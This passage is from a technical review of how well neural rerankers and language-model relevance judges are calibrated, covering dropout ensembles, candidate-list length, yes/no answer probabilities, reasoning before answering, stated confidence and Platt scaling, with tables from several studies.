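Ensembles and repeated passes require much more computation. With five models, a search engine can score only a fifth as many documents in the same time. Cohen and colleagues relied on the last-layer theorem to avoid most of this extra computation. They added two small layers on top of each ranker and applied dropout only there, so the large network runs once for each query-document pair and only the small layers run 150 times. The network learns the dropout rate during training.

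Ranking each document by the mean of its 150 scores worked about as well as using an ordinary ranker's single score. To use the spread of the scores as well, Cohen and colleagues ranked each document by the mean of only its lowest scores (a pessimistic view) or only its highest (an optimistic one). The table gives nDCG over the top 200 passages on DL19.

| Ranker | Ordinary | Mean of 150 scores | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
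|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two layers | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.598 | 0.597 |
| BERT, four layers | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.605 | 0.606 |
| Conv-KNRM | 0.565 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.584 |

Cohen and colleagues report an improvement of 3% to 5%. Oddly, raising the scores of uncertain documents helps as much as lowering them. If the benefit came from caution, the optimistic ranking, which raises those scores, should have done worse than ranking by the mean. The gain may instead come from something else, such as the shape of each document's score distribution.

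The spread also helped a separate model set the cutoff for the list. This model reached 79.9% of the best possible F1 on DL19 with the dropout version of the four-layer BERT, compared with 73.6% with the ordinary version.

For both BERT models, the 150 scores varied least for the documents with the highest scores and more for lower-ranked ones. Averaging therefore barely changes the top scores, which matter most to a system that keeps only the best passages. Dropout in the last layers also cannot reveal mistakes made earlier in the network. If the earlier layers convert an irrelevant passage into nearly the same vector as a relevant one, all 150 scores will be high.

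### Why averaging cannot correct the base rate

Averaging several models' predictions makes extreme probabilities less extreme when the models disagree. For example, predictions of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.83. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, such as the shift in probabilities that comes from training on the same sampled negatives.

Suppose a document has a 10% chance of being relevant, and sampling has raised every model's logit by 3. Three models whose logits differ only by chance might then predict 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86. Their mean is 0.67, which is barely closer to 0.10 than the middle model's 0.69.

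Averaging several models' probabilities can increase overprediction when those probabilities are low, because it pulls them towards 0.5 and not towards the base rate. Three models with logits of −5.6, −4.6 and −3.6 predict 0.004, 0.010 and 0.027, with a mean of 0.013. If the true probability is 0.010, the mean predicts 13 relevant documents among 1,000 such candidates, when the expected number is 10. The Bayesian limit on confidence has the same problem. A probability close to 0.5 is cautious when half of all pairs are relevant, but it is far too high for an unfamiliar document in a collection where one document in a thousand is relevant.

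### Overestimated documents at the top of the list

A ranker's errors vary from document to document, and sorting by score brings those with large upward errors to the top. The more candidates the ranker scores, the more chances it has to make a large error. Suppose the logits of non-relevant passages follow a bell curve with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5, and a query has four relevant passages with scores above 0.5, all among the first 100 candidates.

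| Non-relevant candidates | Typical highest score among them | Number scored above 0.5 | Share of relevant passages above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 3.8 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 38 | 9% |

A passage's score doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but the probability that a passage scoring above 0.5 is relevant differs greatly between the first and last rows.

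Selecting the highest scores doesn't in itself spoil calibration. If a ranker is calibrated on lists of 10,000 candidates, 90% of the passages it scores 0.9 are relevant, even if they are all at the top of their lists. The ranker overpredicts relevance when a developer calibrates it on short lists and then uses it on long ones. This is the base-rate problem from the previous section, except that the added candidates may also be unlike the training data.

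### Tests with more candidates

*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested how the number of documents reranked affects the ranking. It used five rerankers, including bge-reranker-v2-m3, to rerank between 10 and more than 5,000 candidates per query from BM25 and two commercial embedding models. The eight datasets included scientific claims, literary quotations, financial filings and company documentation. The study measured Recall@10, the share of a query's relevant documents that reach the top ten.

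Reranking fewer than 100 candidates usually improved recall. Beyond 100, recall generally fell, often below that of the embedding models without reranking. The exception was BM25 candidates on the company datasets, where reranking more documents kept helping. BM25 had about half the recall of the embedding models there, so lengthening its candidate list could add many more relevant documents.

Some of the mistakes were extreme. For a SciFact claim about how a chemical binds to two related ion channels, the embedding model ranked a paper on the structure of one of the channels first and a trial of exercise for older people below 3,600 other documents. Reranking with bge-reranker-v2-m3 moved the exercise trial to third and the ion-channel paper to 35th. Jacob and colleagues looked for such cases among queries whose recall had fallen, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.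 The abstract of the paper's first version said that rerankers frequently gave high scores to documents with no overlap with the query. The July 2025 revision dropped this claim from the abstract and described the decline as gradual.

Jacob and colleagues conjecture that rerankers train on too few negatives, but they did not test this by training a reranker with more. For a pair of models called mGTE, the developers trained the embedding model with 16,384 random negatives at a time, but the reranker with only four. If a reranker's negatives come mainly from search results, its training data contain few texts as far off topic as the exercise trial.

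When recall falls, non-relevant documents have overtaken relevant ones, but their scores may still be low. The non-relevant exercise trial could have scored 0.95 against 0.60 for the relevant ion-channel paper, or 0.03 against 0.02. A score of 0.95 would severely overestimate the trial's probability of relevance, while 0.03 would correctly indicate that the trial was unlikely to be relevant.

Later studies also don't report probabilities of relevance. In *SciRet* (2026), for example, when a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO reranked scientific texts, the share of relevant results in the top five fell from 0.600 to 0.404 in a small test and to 0.368 in one with five times as much material. This is further evidence that unfamiliar text and longer lists harm rankings.

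In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) looked for the best number of candidates to rerank, or depth, for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, using relevance labels from GPT-4o-mini. Many queries reached their best DCG@10 at a shallow depth, and reranking more candidates either didn't improve it or lowered it. When the candidates came from SPLADE, a stronger first step than BM25, the best depth for monoT5 averaged about 20. Choosing the best depth for every query improved ranking by more than 7% over reranking 1,000 candidates. That gain is partly a matter of definition, because 1,000 was one of the depths compared and the best depth can't do worse than it. MS MARCO was also familiar text for monoT5, so unfamiliar data cannot be the only reason longer lists do harm.

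Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, tested two decision models, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, on the 300 SciFact test queries. Increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 100 added one relevant document for each of eight queries. Jev's nDCG@10 rose from 0.780 to 0.785 and OpenAI's fell from 0.754 to 0.753, but neither change was statistically clear. With Jev, results got worse for 16 queries and better for 6. With OpenAI, they got worse for 22 and better for 7. Jacob and colleagues saw the decline begin at about 100 candidates, so this test cannot show whether decision models avoid it.

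Tatar and Şener also report average scores, which roughly indicate how the two models score easy and hard candidates. In lists filled up with random documents, documents without a relevance label averaged 0.020 from Jev and 0.002 from OpenAI. Among the top 50 results of an embedding model, the averages were 0.097 and 0.060. A few random documents could still have scored high despite the low averages.

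For the embedding model's 50 candidates, Jev's scores add up to 5.6 relevant documents per query and OpenAI's to 3.8, but only one is labelled relevant. For the lists with random documents, the sums are 2.9 and 1.1, and 1.1 documents are labelled relevant. Part of the excess may be real relevance, because SciFact's labels are incomplete and the models' question counted any document that bears on the claim. Having people judge the high-scoring unlabelled documents would show how much of the excess is overprediction.

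## Language models as rankers: answer probabilities, question wording and stated confidence

A developer can use a general language model as a ranker, without training it on relevance labels, by asking it whether a passage is relevant. The resulting probability depends on the wording of the question, the answer options and whether the model writes anything before it answers. Each can greatly change the calibration while barely affecting the ranking.

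### From words to a probability

The usual method compares the logits of "yes" and "no" and ignores all other tokens. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.02, while the other 0.92 goes to openings such as "The" or "This". A softmax over the two answers raises the probability of "yes" to 0.75. Dinzinger and colleagues instead used the probability that the first token is "yes", here 0.06, for the untuned language models in their study. The two methods agree only if the model nearly always starts with one of the two words.

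With only two answers, the model has no suitable option for a passage that helps but doesn't fully answer the query. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, therefore offered a Google language model several levels, such as "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant". They gave the levels the values 0, 1 and 2, applied a softmax to the levels' log-likelihoods, and ranked passages by the expected grade:

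expected grade = Σ p_k y_k

p_k is the probability of level k and y_k is its value. On eight BEIR collections, the average nDCG@10 rose from 0.477 with yes/no answers to 0.499 with three levels and 0.502 with a scale from 0 to 4. Scales up to 0–8 worked about equally well, and longer ones did worse. Ranking by the level the model wrote, instead of by the likelihoods, reduced nDCG@10 to 0.399 with three levels, because many passages were tied.

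An expected grade is not a probability of relevance. The two invented passages below have the same expected grade.

| | Not relevant | Somewhat relevant | Highly relevant | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage X | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Passage Y | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

If only the top level counts as relevant, X has a probability of 0.20 and Y has 0.50. If the middle level also counts, X has 0.90 and Y has 0.60. To get a probability, a developer has to choose a threshold and add up the probabilities of the levels above it. *Beyond Yes and No* measured only ranking and warns that better ranking doesn't always improve calibration.

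### Why the likelihood of a word differs from a frequency

A language model is first trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, so the probability it assigns to "yes" reflects how often "yes" follows similar prompts in that text. Later training to follow instructions changes that probability. Neither kind of training adjusts it to match how often assessors find passages relevant.

Language models also give some answers a higher probability than others whatever the passage contains. Suppose a model makes "yes" four times as likely as "no" for a blank passage and twelve times as likely for a real one, which is a probability of 0.92. Dividing the real passage's odds by four removes the model's general bias towards "yes" and leaves odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) describes AnyJev, an open imitation of Jev that divides out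 a prior for each label and averages over different orders of the answer options. In the example, dividing by four would give the blank passage a probability of 0.5, which is far too high if few candidates are relevant.

The errors also depend on the type of question. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compared Jev with two open language models, Qwen and Gemma. Jev was well calibrated when it chose among several options, while Gemma gave its preferred option an average probability of 0.936 and was right only 72.8% of the time. On single yes/no questions, Jev was slightly underconfident and often gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 when it was the correct answer. But when the models were asked separately about each of 28 emotions that a text might express, all three gave "yes" too high a probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 for Jev, 0.161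 for Gemma and 0.119 for Qwen.

Usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply, but a question about a single emotion doesn't include this information. Similarly, when a ranker is given one passage at a time, its input doesn't show how many of the other candidates answer the query.

### Three versions of the same language model

Early tests of Jev compared it with rerankers built on other, mostly smaller language models, so they could not separate the effect of decision tuning from that of the underlying model. Dinzinger and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each of six Qwen models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters: the untuned chat model, a decision model from either the open Kev family or Cloudflare's Clef family, and a reranker tuned on relevance labels.

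All the models rescored the top 100 BM25 candidates. The researchers asked the untuned and decision models whether the passage answers the query, while the rerankers used the prompts they were trained with. The table gives the ECE on the judged pairs of DL19 to DL23, averaged over the five years.

| Language model | Untuned | Decision model | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.750 | 0.503 (Kev) | 0.511 (Qwen3-Reranker) |
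| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.617 | 0.336 (Kev) | 0.243 (Prism) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.181 | 0.132 (Kev) | 0.218 (Prism) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.231 | 0.113 (Kev) | 0.257 (Qwen3-Reranker) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.165 | 0.160 (Kev), 0.112 (Clef-Flash) | 0.242 (Prism), 0.111 (their own) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.117 | 0.076 (Kev), 0.091 (Clef) | 0.110 (their own) |

Jev, whose underlying language model is not public, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.075. The smallest untuned model output "yes" for almost every passage. When every prediction is close to 1, ECE is about 1 minus the proportion of relevant passages, so this model's ECE of 0.750 implies that about a quarter of the judged passages were relevant.

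At 4 billion parameters and above, the decision models were better calibrated than the published rerankers but did not rank better. Up to 9 billion parameters, the rerankers' average nDCG@10 over ten collections was 0.05 to 0.29 higher than the decision models', which never beat the untuned models by more than 0.007. At 27 billion parameters, Kev and the researchers' own reranker scored nearly the same, at 0.601 and 0.596.

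The decision models' advantage is much smaller on the Brier score. Kev-4B scored 0.175 and Prism-4B scored 0.172, although Prism's ECE was far higher. Always predicting a base rate of one quarter would score about 0.19, so neither model did much better than that.

The table also makes the decision models look slightly better calibrated than they are, because the researchers ran each model in two modes and reported the better-calibrated result. In isolated mode, the input contains the query and one passage. In joint mode, it contains all 100 candidates, and the model answers a separate question about each.

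| Decision model | ECE, isolated | ECE, joint |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Kev-4B | 0.132 | 0.201 |
| Kev-8B | 0.154 | 0.113 |
| Kev-9B | 0.221 | 0.160 |
| Kev-27B | 0.180 | 0.076 |
| Clef | 0.153 | 0.091 |

The advantage of Kev-9B, Kev-27B and Clef in the main table depends on joint mode. In isolated mode, all three were worse calibrated than the untuned models they came from. Seeing all the candidates, as in joint mode, may help a model judge how many are relevant. But joint mode can also harm the ranking. It lowered Kev-8B's nDCG@10 on the TREC sets from 0.538 to 0.493, even though the model's calibration improved. Dinzinger and colleagues suggest that the input is too long for the smaller Kev models. A hundred TREC passages take up about 13,000 tokens, while the documentation for two of those models lists a maximum training length of 7,552 tokens.

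### Changing one sentence of the question

Dinzinger and colleagues then repeated every run of the untuned and decision models with a question from S1Rank, an earlier test of Jev as a reranker. This question asks whether the passage is relevant, meaning that it answers the query or contains "information that directly addresses it". The table gives results for the TREC sets, with Jev, Kev and Clef-Flash in joint mode.

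| Model | ECE, "answers the query" | ECE, "relevant" | nDCG@10, "answers the query" | nDCG@10, "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.622 | 0.627 |
| Kev-27B | 0.076 | 0.156 | 0.633 | 0.635 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.112 | 0.140 | 0.566 | 0.570 |
| Kev-8B | 0.113 | 0.243 | 0.493 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.231 | 0.383 | 0.540 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untuned | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.596 | 0.599 |

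The looser question tripled Jev's calibration error but barely changed its ranking. Kev-8B's error more than doubled, to nearly that of Qwen3-Reranker-8B (0.257). Kev-27B became worse calibrated than the researchers' own 27-billion-parameter reranker (0.110). The untuned Qwen3-8B was affected as much as the decision models, so sensitivity to wording doesn't come from decision tuning. A few models barely changed, including Laya, another open decision model, whose ECE was 0.127 with one question and 0.131 with the other.

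Models could answer the looser question correctly and still have a higher calibration error, because the labels count only grade 2 and above as relevant. In the TREC data of Yu and colleagues, a model perfectly calibrated for grade 1 or higher would have an ECE of at least 0.22 against these labels, about the same as Jev's. S1Rank's question probably covers only some of the grade 1 passages, which by TREC's definition don't answer the query. Dinzinger and colleagues measured calibration only at grade 2, so we can't tell how much of the change is error and how much comes from correctly answering a different question.

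A probability of relevance can therefore be calibrated for only one definition of relevance at a time. With a decision model or an untuned language model, the developer states that definition in the question. With a tuned reranker, the definition comes from its training labels. Dinzinger and colleagues did not vary the rerankers' prompts.

The definition of relevance that suits TREC may not suit every product. A legal search tool might need every document that bears on a case, including those that don't answer anything on their own, so the probabilities from the stricter question would be too low. Dinzinger and colleagues chose their question before the experiment to match TREC's labels and tried only one alternative, so the range of errors across other reasonable wordings is unknown. In *Beyond Ranking* (2026), Zhuang, Ma and colleagues gave models ordered relevance levels to choose from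 instead of a yes/no question, and found that none of the models they tested, including Jev, had calibrated native probabilities.

### Filtering and counting with the probabilities

Dinzinger and colleagues tested filtering by keeping every passage with a probability of at least 0.5. The table compares that set's F1 with the F1 at the best threshold for each collection.

| Model | ECE | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at the best threshold |
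|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.132 | 0.426 | 0.440 |
| Prism-4B | 0.218 | 0.510 | 0.538 |
| Kev-8B | 0.113 | 0.340 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.257 | 0.463 | 0.553 |
| Clef-Flash (9B) | 0.112 | 0.471 | 0.488 |
| Prism-9B | 0.242 | 0.507 | 0.547 |
| Their own reranker (9B) | 0.111 | 0.466 | 0.530 |

The published rerankers kept better sets of passages than the decision models of the same size, although the rerankers were worse calibrated. The decision models did worse because they scored too many non-relevant passages above relevant ones. Changing their threshold would help little, since 0.5 was already close to the best. Calibration still mattered for the rerankers. Qwen3-Reranker-8B lost 0.09 in F1 because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for its scores.

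Dinzinger and colleagues conclude that up to 9 billion parameters, a reranker keeps the better set of results. Their own 9-billion-parameter reranker is a slight exception. It ranked much better than Clef-Flash and had almost the same ECE, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was marginally lower because few of its probabilities reached 0.5. Models with nearly equal ECE can therefore differ in how well a given threshold works.

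At 27 billion parameters, Kev and the reranker ranked about equally well, but with a threshold of 0.5, Kev's F1 was 0.572 and the reranker's was 0.483. The researchers attribute this difference to calibration. But the best threshold would have raised the reranker's F1 only to 0.542, so a poorly placed threshold explains about two-thirds of the difference. The rest may be because the reranker's scores are less comparable between queries, or because its ranking is worse below the top ten.

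In the count test, the untuned Qwen3.8-27B gave the best estimates of the number of relevant passages per query. It was off by 5.8 passages on average, compared with 6.0 for Kev-27B and 6.3 for Jev, although both had a lower ECE than Qwen3.8-27B. Kev-8B was off by 7.6 and Qwen3-Reranker-8B by 12.9. Always guessing the collection's median, which a developer would need labels to know, was off by 8.6.

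The wording of the question mattered here too. With S1Rank's question, Jev's error rose from 6.3 to 11.3 passages, and the best decision model, Clef, had an error of 8.4. None of the decision models was much better than the median guess with this question.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The score still comes from the logits of the answer tokens, but those logits now also depend on the reasoning text. If r stands for a possible text, the model's overall probability of answering "true" is

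P(true) = Σ P(r) P(true | r)

A ranker that writes one text uses only one of these terms. If the text ends by concluding that the passage is relevant, "true" is almost certain to follow. Suppose 70% of the texts the model might write for a passage end that way. The score will then be close to 1 in 70% of runs and close to 0 in the rest, so it will almost never be near 0.70.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained rerankers with and without reasoning on the same 386,000 MS MARCO examples. On DL19, both 7-billion-parameter versions gave about 70% of passages a score below 0.1. The version without reasoning scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% above 0.9, while the version with reasoning scored almost none between 0.1 and 0.9 and 29.0% above 0.9.

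One passage for the query "how to help a jammed finger" mainly compares jammed fingers with broken ones, but mentions that a splint can treat both. The reranker without reasoning gave it 0.374. The reranker with reasoning described the passage as "somewhat relevant", treated this as enough for "true", and gave it 0.999, a score that doesn't reflect the doubt in its reasoning.

On DL19, only 65.9% of the passages that the reasoning version scored above 0.5 were relevant, even though nearly all the passages in that group scored above 0.9. Passages without a judgment may account for part of this gap.

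Averaging the scores from eight reasoning texts moved about 20% of the scores back into the middle range. The score for the jammed-finger passage became 0.877, about what seven "true" answers out of eight would give. Average nDCG@10 on the five TREC sets rose from 0.574 to 0.592, still below the 0.624 of the version without reasoning. An average of eight is also imprecise, typically off by about 0.16 if the model's overall probability is 0.70. Even a perfect average would measure only how often the model judges the passage relevant, which may differ from how often assessors do.

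In *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter reranker had an expected calibration error of 0.106 on BEIR without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Most scores were near 0 or 1 even without reasoning, so reasoning made an existing problem worse. Many BEIR collections have incomplete labels, which may have raised both figures.

Reasoning also made the model output "true" more often. The test used sets of MS MARCO passages with two non-relevant passages for every relevant one, as in training. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

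| 8B reranker | Relevant passages accepted | Non-relevant passages rejected | Accepted passages that are relevant, base rate 33% | Same, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.5% | 94.2% | 69% | 19% |
| With reasoning | 35.9% | 85.5% | 55% | 12% |

The reasoning version found more of the relevant passages, but it also accepted more than twice as many non-relevant ones. These false positives matter more in a real candidate list, where a larger share of the passages is non-relevant.

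Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested whether larger models or better training would remove reasoning models' disadvantage in ranking. A fine-tuned Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters reached an nDCG@10 of 0.737 on DL19 without reasoning and 0.701 with it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct "true" or "false" answers. The reasoning models matched the non-reasoning models' classification accuracy in eight of nine comparisons but ranked worse in all nine. Classification accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each passage's score falls, while ranking also depends on small differences between passages on the same side.

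Chen and colleagues also trained a model to give its label both before and after its reasoning. On DL19, ranking by the first label gave an nDCG@10 of 0.727, and ranking by the second gave 0.682. They take this as evidence that the reasoning text weakens the ranking signal. But the model may simply copy the first label when it gives the second, which would make the second score extreme regardless of the reasoning.

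All three studies used MS MARCO examples with reasoning texts from one model, DeepSeek-R1, although Chen and colleagues found the same disadvantage with texts from Gemini 3 Pro. There is therefore strong evidence that training on reasoning texts harms rankings, but only Lu and colleagues measured how it affects calibration, using the ECE.

### Confidence stated in words

A developer can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, gave Qwen2.5 models 100 passages at a time and asked for a ranked list, followed by an estimate of the list's quality, such as 0.85. The models' stated confidence was above 0.8 for most queries, well above the actual quality. Increasing the model size from 7 to 32 billion parameters did not solve the problem.

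This figure describes a whole list, not the relevance of one passage. One of the study's measures is the share of relevant passages in the top ten. The expected share equals the average probability of relevance of those ten passages, so overstating it means overestimating that average. But the figure doesn't show which of the ten are doubtful, so it can't help a developer decide which ones to drop.

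Guo and colleagues obtained better estimates by generating 20 more rankings for each query and measuring how closely they agreed with the original one. For the share of relevant passages in the top ten, this gave an ECE of 0.158 to 0.171 across four models. However, agreement can be high for a poor ranking, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. It can also be low for a good ranking if the query has many relevant passages, because each run may put a different selection of them at the top.

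They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assess its own lists. One version wrote a single number for the list's quality, and the other wrote a 1 or 0 for each top passage. The single number was slightly better at distinguishing good lists from bad ones but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.394 compared with 0.188 for the passage-by-passage version. Judging passages one at a time may be easier to learn than estimating a ranking measure directly.

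Yu and colleagues gave the language model Llama 2 the instructions written for human assessors and asked it to state a grade for each passage. On TREC, the ECE was 1.246 grades, about four times that of an uncorrected BERT ranker. Many of the stated grades must have been too high, because the average true grade was only about 0.7 and underestimates alone could not produce an error this large.

### Scoring the explanations instead of the passage

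Yu and colleagues' own method uses the language model's explanations instead of its grades. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, first explains in words how a passage relates to the query. A BERT ranker then reads only the explanation, without the query or the passage, and learns to predict the human grade. The researchers tried two kinds of explanation:

- In the literal version, Llama 2 decides whether the passage is relevant and explains why.
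- In the conditional version, it writes one argument that the passage is relevant and another that it is not.

Since a single explanation may be wrong, the method samples several and merges them. It splits each new explanation into sentences and keeps only those that differ enough from the sentences already collected, until it reaches a limit on sentences or samples. The merged text is short when the samples agree, but longer when they conflict, because it then includes the conflicting statements. BERT can therefore learn to give intermediate scores to passages for which Llama 2 generates conflicting explanations.

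The table compares the method with the stated grades and with two BERT rankers that read the query and passage. The ECE is measured in grades, which run from 0 to 3 for TREC and from 0 to 4 for NTCIR.

| Method | TREC nDCG@10 | TREC ECE | NTCIR nDCG@10 | NTCIR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO, uncorrected | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.799 |
| General BERT, trained on query and passage | 0.327 | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.546 |
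| Grades stated by Llama 2 | 0.457 | 1.246 | 0.328 | 1.194 |
| General BERT, trained on literal explanations | 0.529 | 0.067 | 0.340 | 0.355 |
| General BERT, trained on conditional explanations | 0.534 | 0.428 | 0.322 | 0.257 |

The ranker in the second row is the fairest comparison, because it had the same starting weights, human grades and training loss as the two in the last rows. Replacing the query and passage with literal explanations cut the ECE from 0.266 to 0.067 on TREC and raised nDCG@10 by 0.20. Conditional explanations had the lowest calibration error on NTCIR, but on TREC their error was higher than the uncorrected ranker's. The TREC test had 67 queries and the NTCIR test only 16, too few to establish which type of explanation is better in general.

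Sampling helped, but less than the explanations themselves. Merging several sampled explanations raised nDCG over the full TREC lists to 0.815, from 0.789 with only the most probable literal explanation. Sampling until Llama 2's verdict matched the human label raised it to 0.883. A real system can't do this, but the result suggests that Llama 2's wrong verdicts limit the method more than BERT's processing of the explanations does.

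The method requires several long outputs from a language model for every query-passage pair, which Yu and colleagues consider too slow for live search. It still needs human grades, because BERT learns the scale of its scores from them.

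## Correcting scores after training, and what the correction leaves

Developers can use human grades with less effort by leaving the ranker as it is and fitting a small function that converts its scores into better probabilities. This correction can remove much of the error in the scale of the scores, but it adds no information about individual documents. It also depends heavily on the grades the developer fits it to.

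### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T:

p = σ(s / T)

A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. Temperature never changes a logit's sign, so it can't move a probability across 0.5. In the four-document example, adding 3 to every logit raised the expected number of relevant documents from 1.02 to 2.85. The temperature with the lowest log loss is then in the hundreds and gives all four documents a probability of about 0.50, so the expected number falls only to 2.0.

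Platt scaling adds an intercept:

p = σ(a s + b)

Setting a = 1 and b = −3 restores the four true probabilities exactly. The developer chooses the a and b that minimize log loss on a set of judged pairs, usually requiring a to be positive so that the ranking stays the same. If the ranker returns a probability instead of a logit, s is the logarithm of its odds.

The intercept matters in practice. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* tested a variant of temperature scaling that picks a temperature for each item. On three two-label datasets, this variant reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the classifiers' confidence in their chosen label to 0.016 or less. But at the same confidence, the accuracy of "relevant" and "non-relevant" decisions still differed by an average of 7, 27 and 57 percentage points on the three datasets.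 With two labels, such a difference means the probabilities of relevance are too high or too low, which an intercept could largely correct.

Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, shows when Platt scaling is exactly right. Suppose the scores of relevant documents follow a bell curve with mean μ₁, those of non-relevant documents follow one with mean μ₀, and both curves have variance v. If a share π of the documents is relevant, Bayes' rule gives

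ln [p / (1 − p)] = s (μ₁ − μ₀) / v + (μ₀² − μ₁²) / (2v) + ln [π / (1 − π)]

This is a straight line in s. The slope a is (μ₁ − μ₀) / v, and the other two terms make up the intercept b. The base rate π appears only in b, so when the ranker is used on a collection with a different base rate, only the intercept has to change, as long as the two bell curves stay the same.

If the variances differ, the log odds also contain a term in s². Suppose relevant documents have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and non-relevant ones a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The probability of relevance then rises until a score of 4 and falls beyond it, because the scores of non-relevant documents are more spread out and make up a growing share of the very high scores. Kweon adds the s² term but restricts it so that the function keeps rising over the whole range of scores, which preserves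 the ranking but doesn't correct the error at the highest scores.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It sorts the n judged pairs by score and finds the values m₁ to m_n that minimise

Σ (y_i − m_i)², subject to m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ m_n

Where the observed frequency of relevance falls as the score rises, the method merges the neighbouring pairs and assigns them their average frequency. In the earlier example, where two groups relevant 40% and 60% of the time were in the wrong order, it gives both 0.50. The method's flexibility is a drawback when judgments are scarce. If the three highest-scoring pairs in the fitting data all happen to be relevant, every later document with a score that high gets a probability of 1.

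### Reading the type of error from the fit

The fitted slope and intercept show what was wrong with the native probabilities. The table gives their values for the invented rankers whose reliability curves appeared earlier.

| Error | a | b | 0.50 becomes | 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Overconfidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Underconfidence | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
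| Overprediction and overconfidence | 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A slope below 1 means the logits are too far from zero. A negative intercept means a native probability of 0.50 is too high. But when the slope is not 1, the intercept alone does not show whether the ranker overpredicts on average. The overconfident ranker in the second row has an intercept of 0, but it underpredicts on average if most of its candidates score 0.10 and 25% of those are relevant.

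Jev's rounding makes its Platt scaling slope harder to interpret. Zhuang and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to log odds, which are infinite for a probability of exactly 1, so they replaced 1 with 0.999999. The log odds are 13.8 for this value and 4.6 for 0.99. With a slope of 0.3 and no intercept, Platt scaling would turn 0.99 into 0.80 and 1.00 into 0.98, although the unrounded probabilities may have been almost the same. The gap depends on the replacement value, which is arbitrary; with 0.999, 1.00 would become 0.89. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

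An error that remains after the best increasing correction needs a different remedy. It may come from documents that have the same score but different true probabilities of relevance, like the forum posts and encyclopaedia articles in the earlier example, or from scores that put documents in the wrong order.

### Seven rankers corrected with one year of judgments

Zhuang and colleagues tested how well Platt scaling carries over to new queries and texts. They compared three cross-encoders, the language model FLAN-UL2, and three decision models (Jev, Clef-Flash and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter pplx-decider). Every ranker read one passage at a time. FLAN-UL2 and the decision models had to choose one of TREC's four grades, and were given the official definitions and a reminder that "related" does not count as relevant.

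Each ranker had its own slope and intercept, fitted on the 2,257 judged pairs of DL19. DL20 was used for development, and DL21, which has a different collection, was kept for the final test. The table gives the DL21 results before and after correction.

| Ranker | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.766 | 0.503 → 0.108 | 0.476 → 0.188 | 2.373 → 0.554 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.811 | 0.291 → 0.121 | 0.280 → 0.177 | 0.984 → 0.523 |
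| monoT5-3B | 0.823 | 0.359 → 0.177 | 0.327 → 0.193 | 1.160 → 0.557 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.831 | 0.248 → 0.124 | 0.237 → 0.171 | 0.783 → 0.514 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.836 | 0.212 → 0.115 | 0.202 → 0.172 | 0.596 → 0.519 |
| Jev | 0.861 | 0.211 → 0.100 | 0.213 → 0.147 | 1.315 → 0.478 |
| pplx-decider | 0.878 | 0.212 → 0.094 | 0.192 → 0.144 | 0.611 → 0.447 |

Platt scaling improved all three error measures for every ranker. On DL20, the rankers' ECE ranged from 0.188 to 0.451 before scaling and from 0.090 to 0.135 after it.

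The correction was incomplete. An ECE of about 0.1 is at least four times what a perfectly calibrated ranker would show by chance on this many independent pairs, and the corrected curves still lay somewhat below the diagonal at high probabilities. Since all seven rankers kept a similar error, the test sets may be part of the cause. For example, if relevant pairs were more common in DL19 than in DL21, every intercept fitted on DL19 would be too high for DL21.

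### Why the remaining differences are mostly in discrimination

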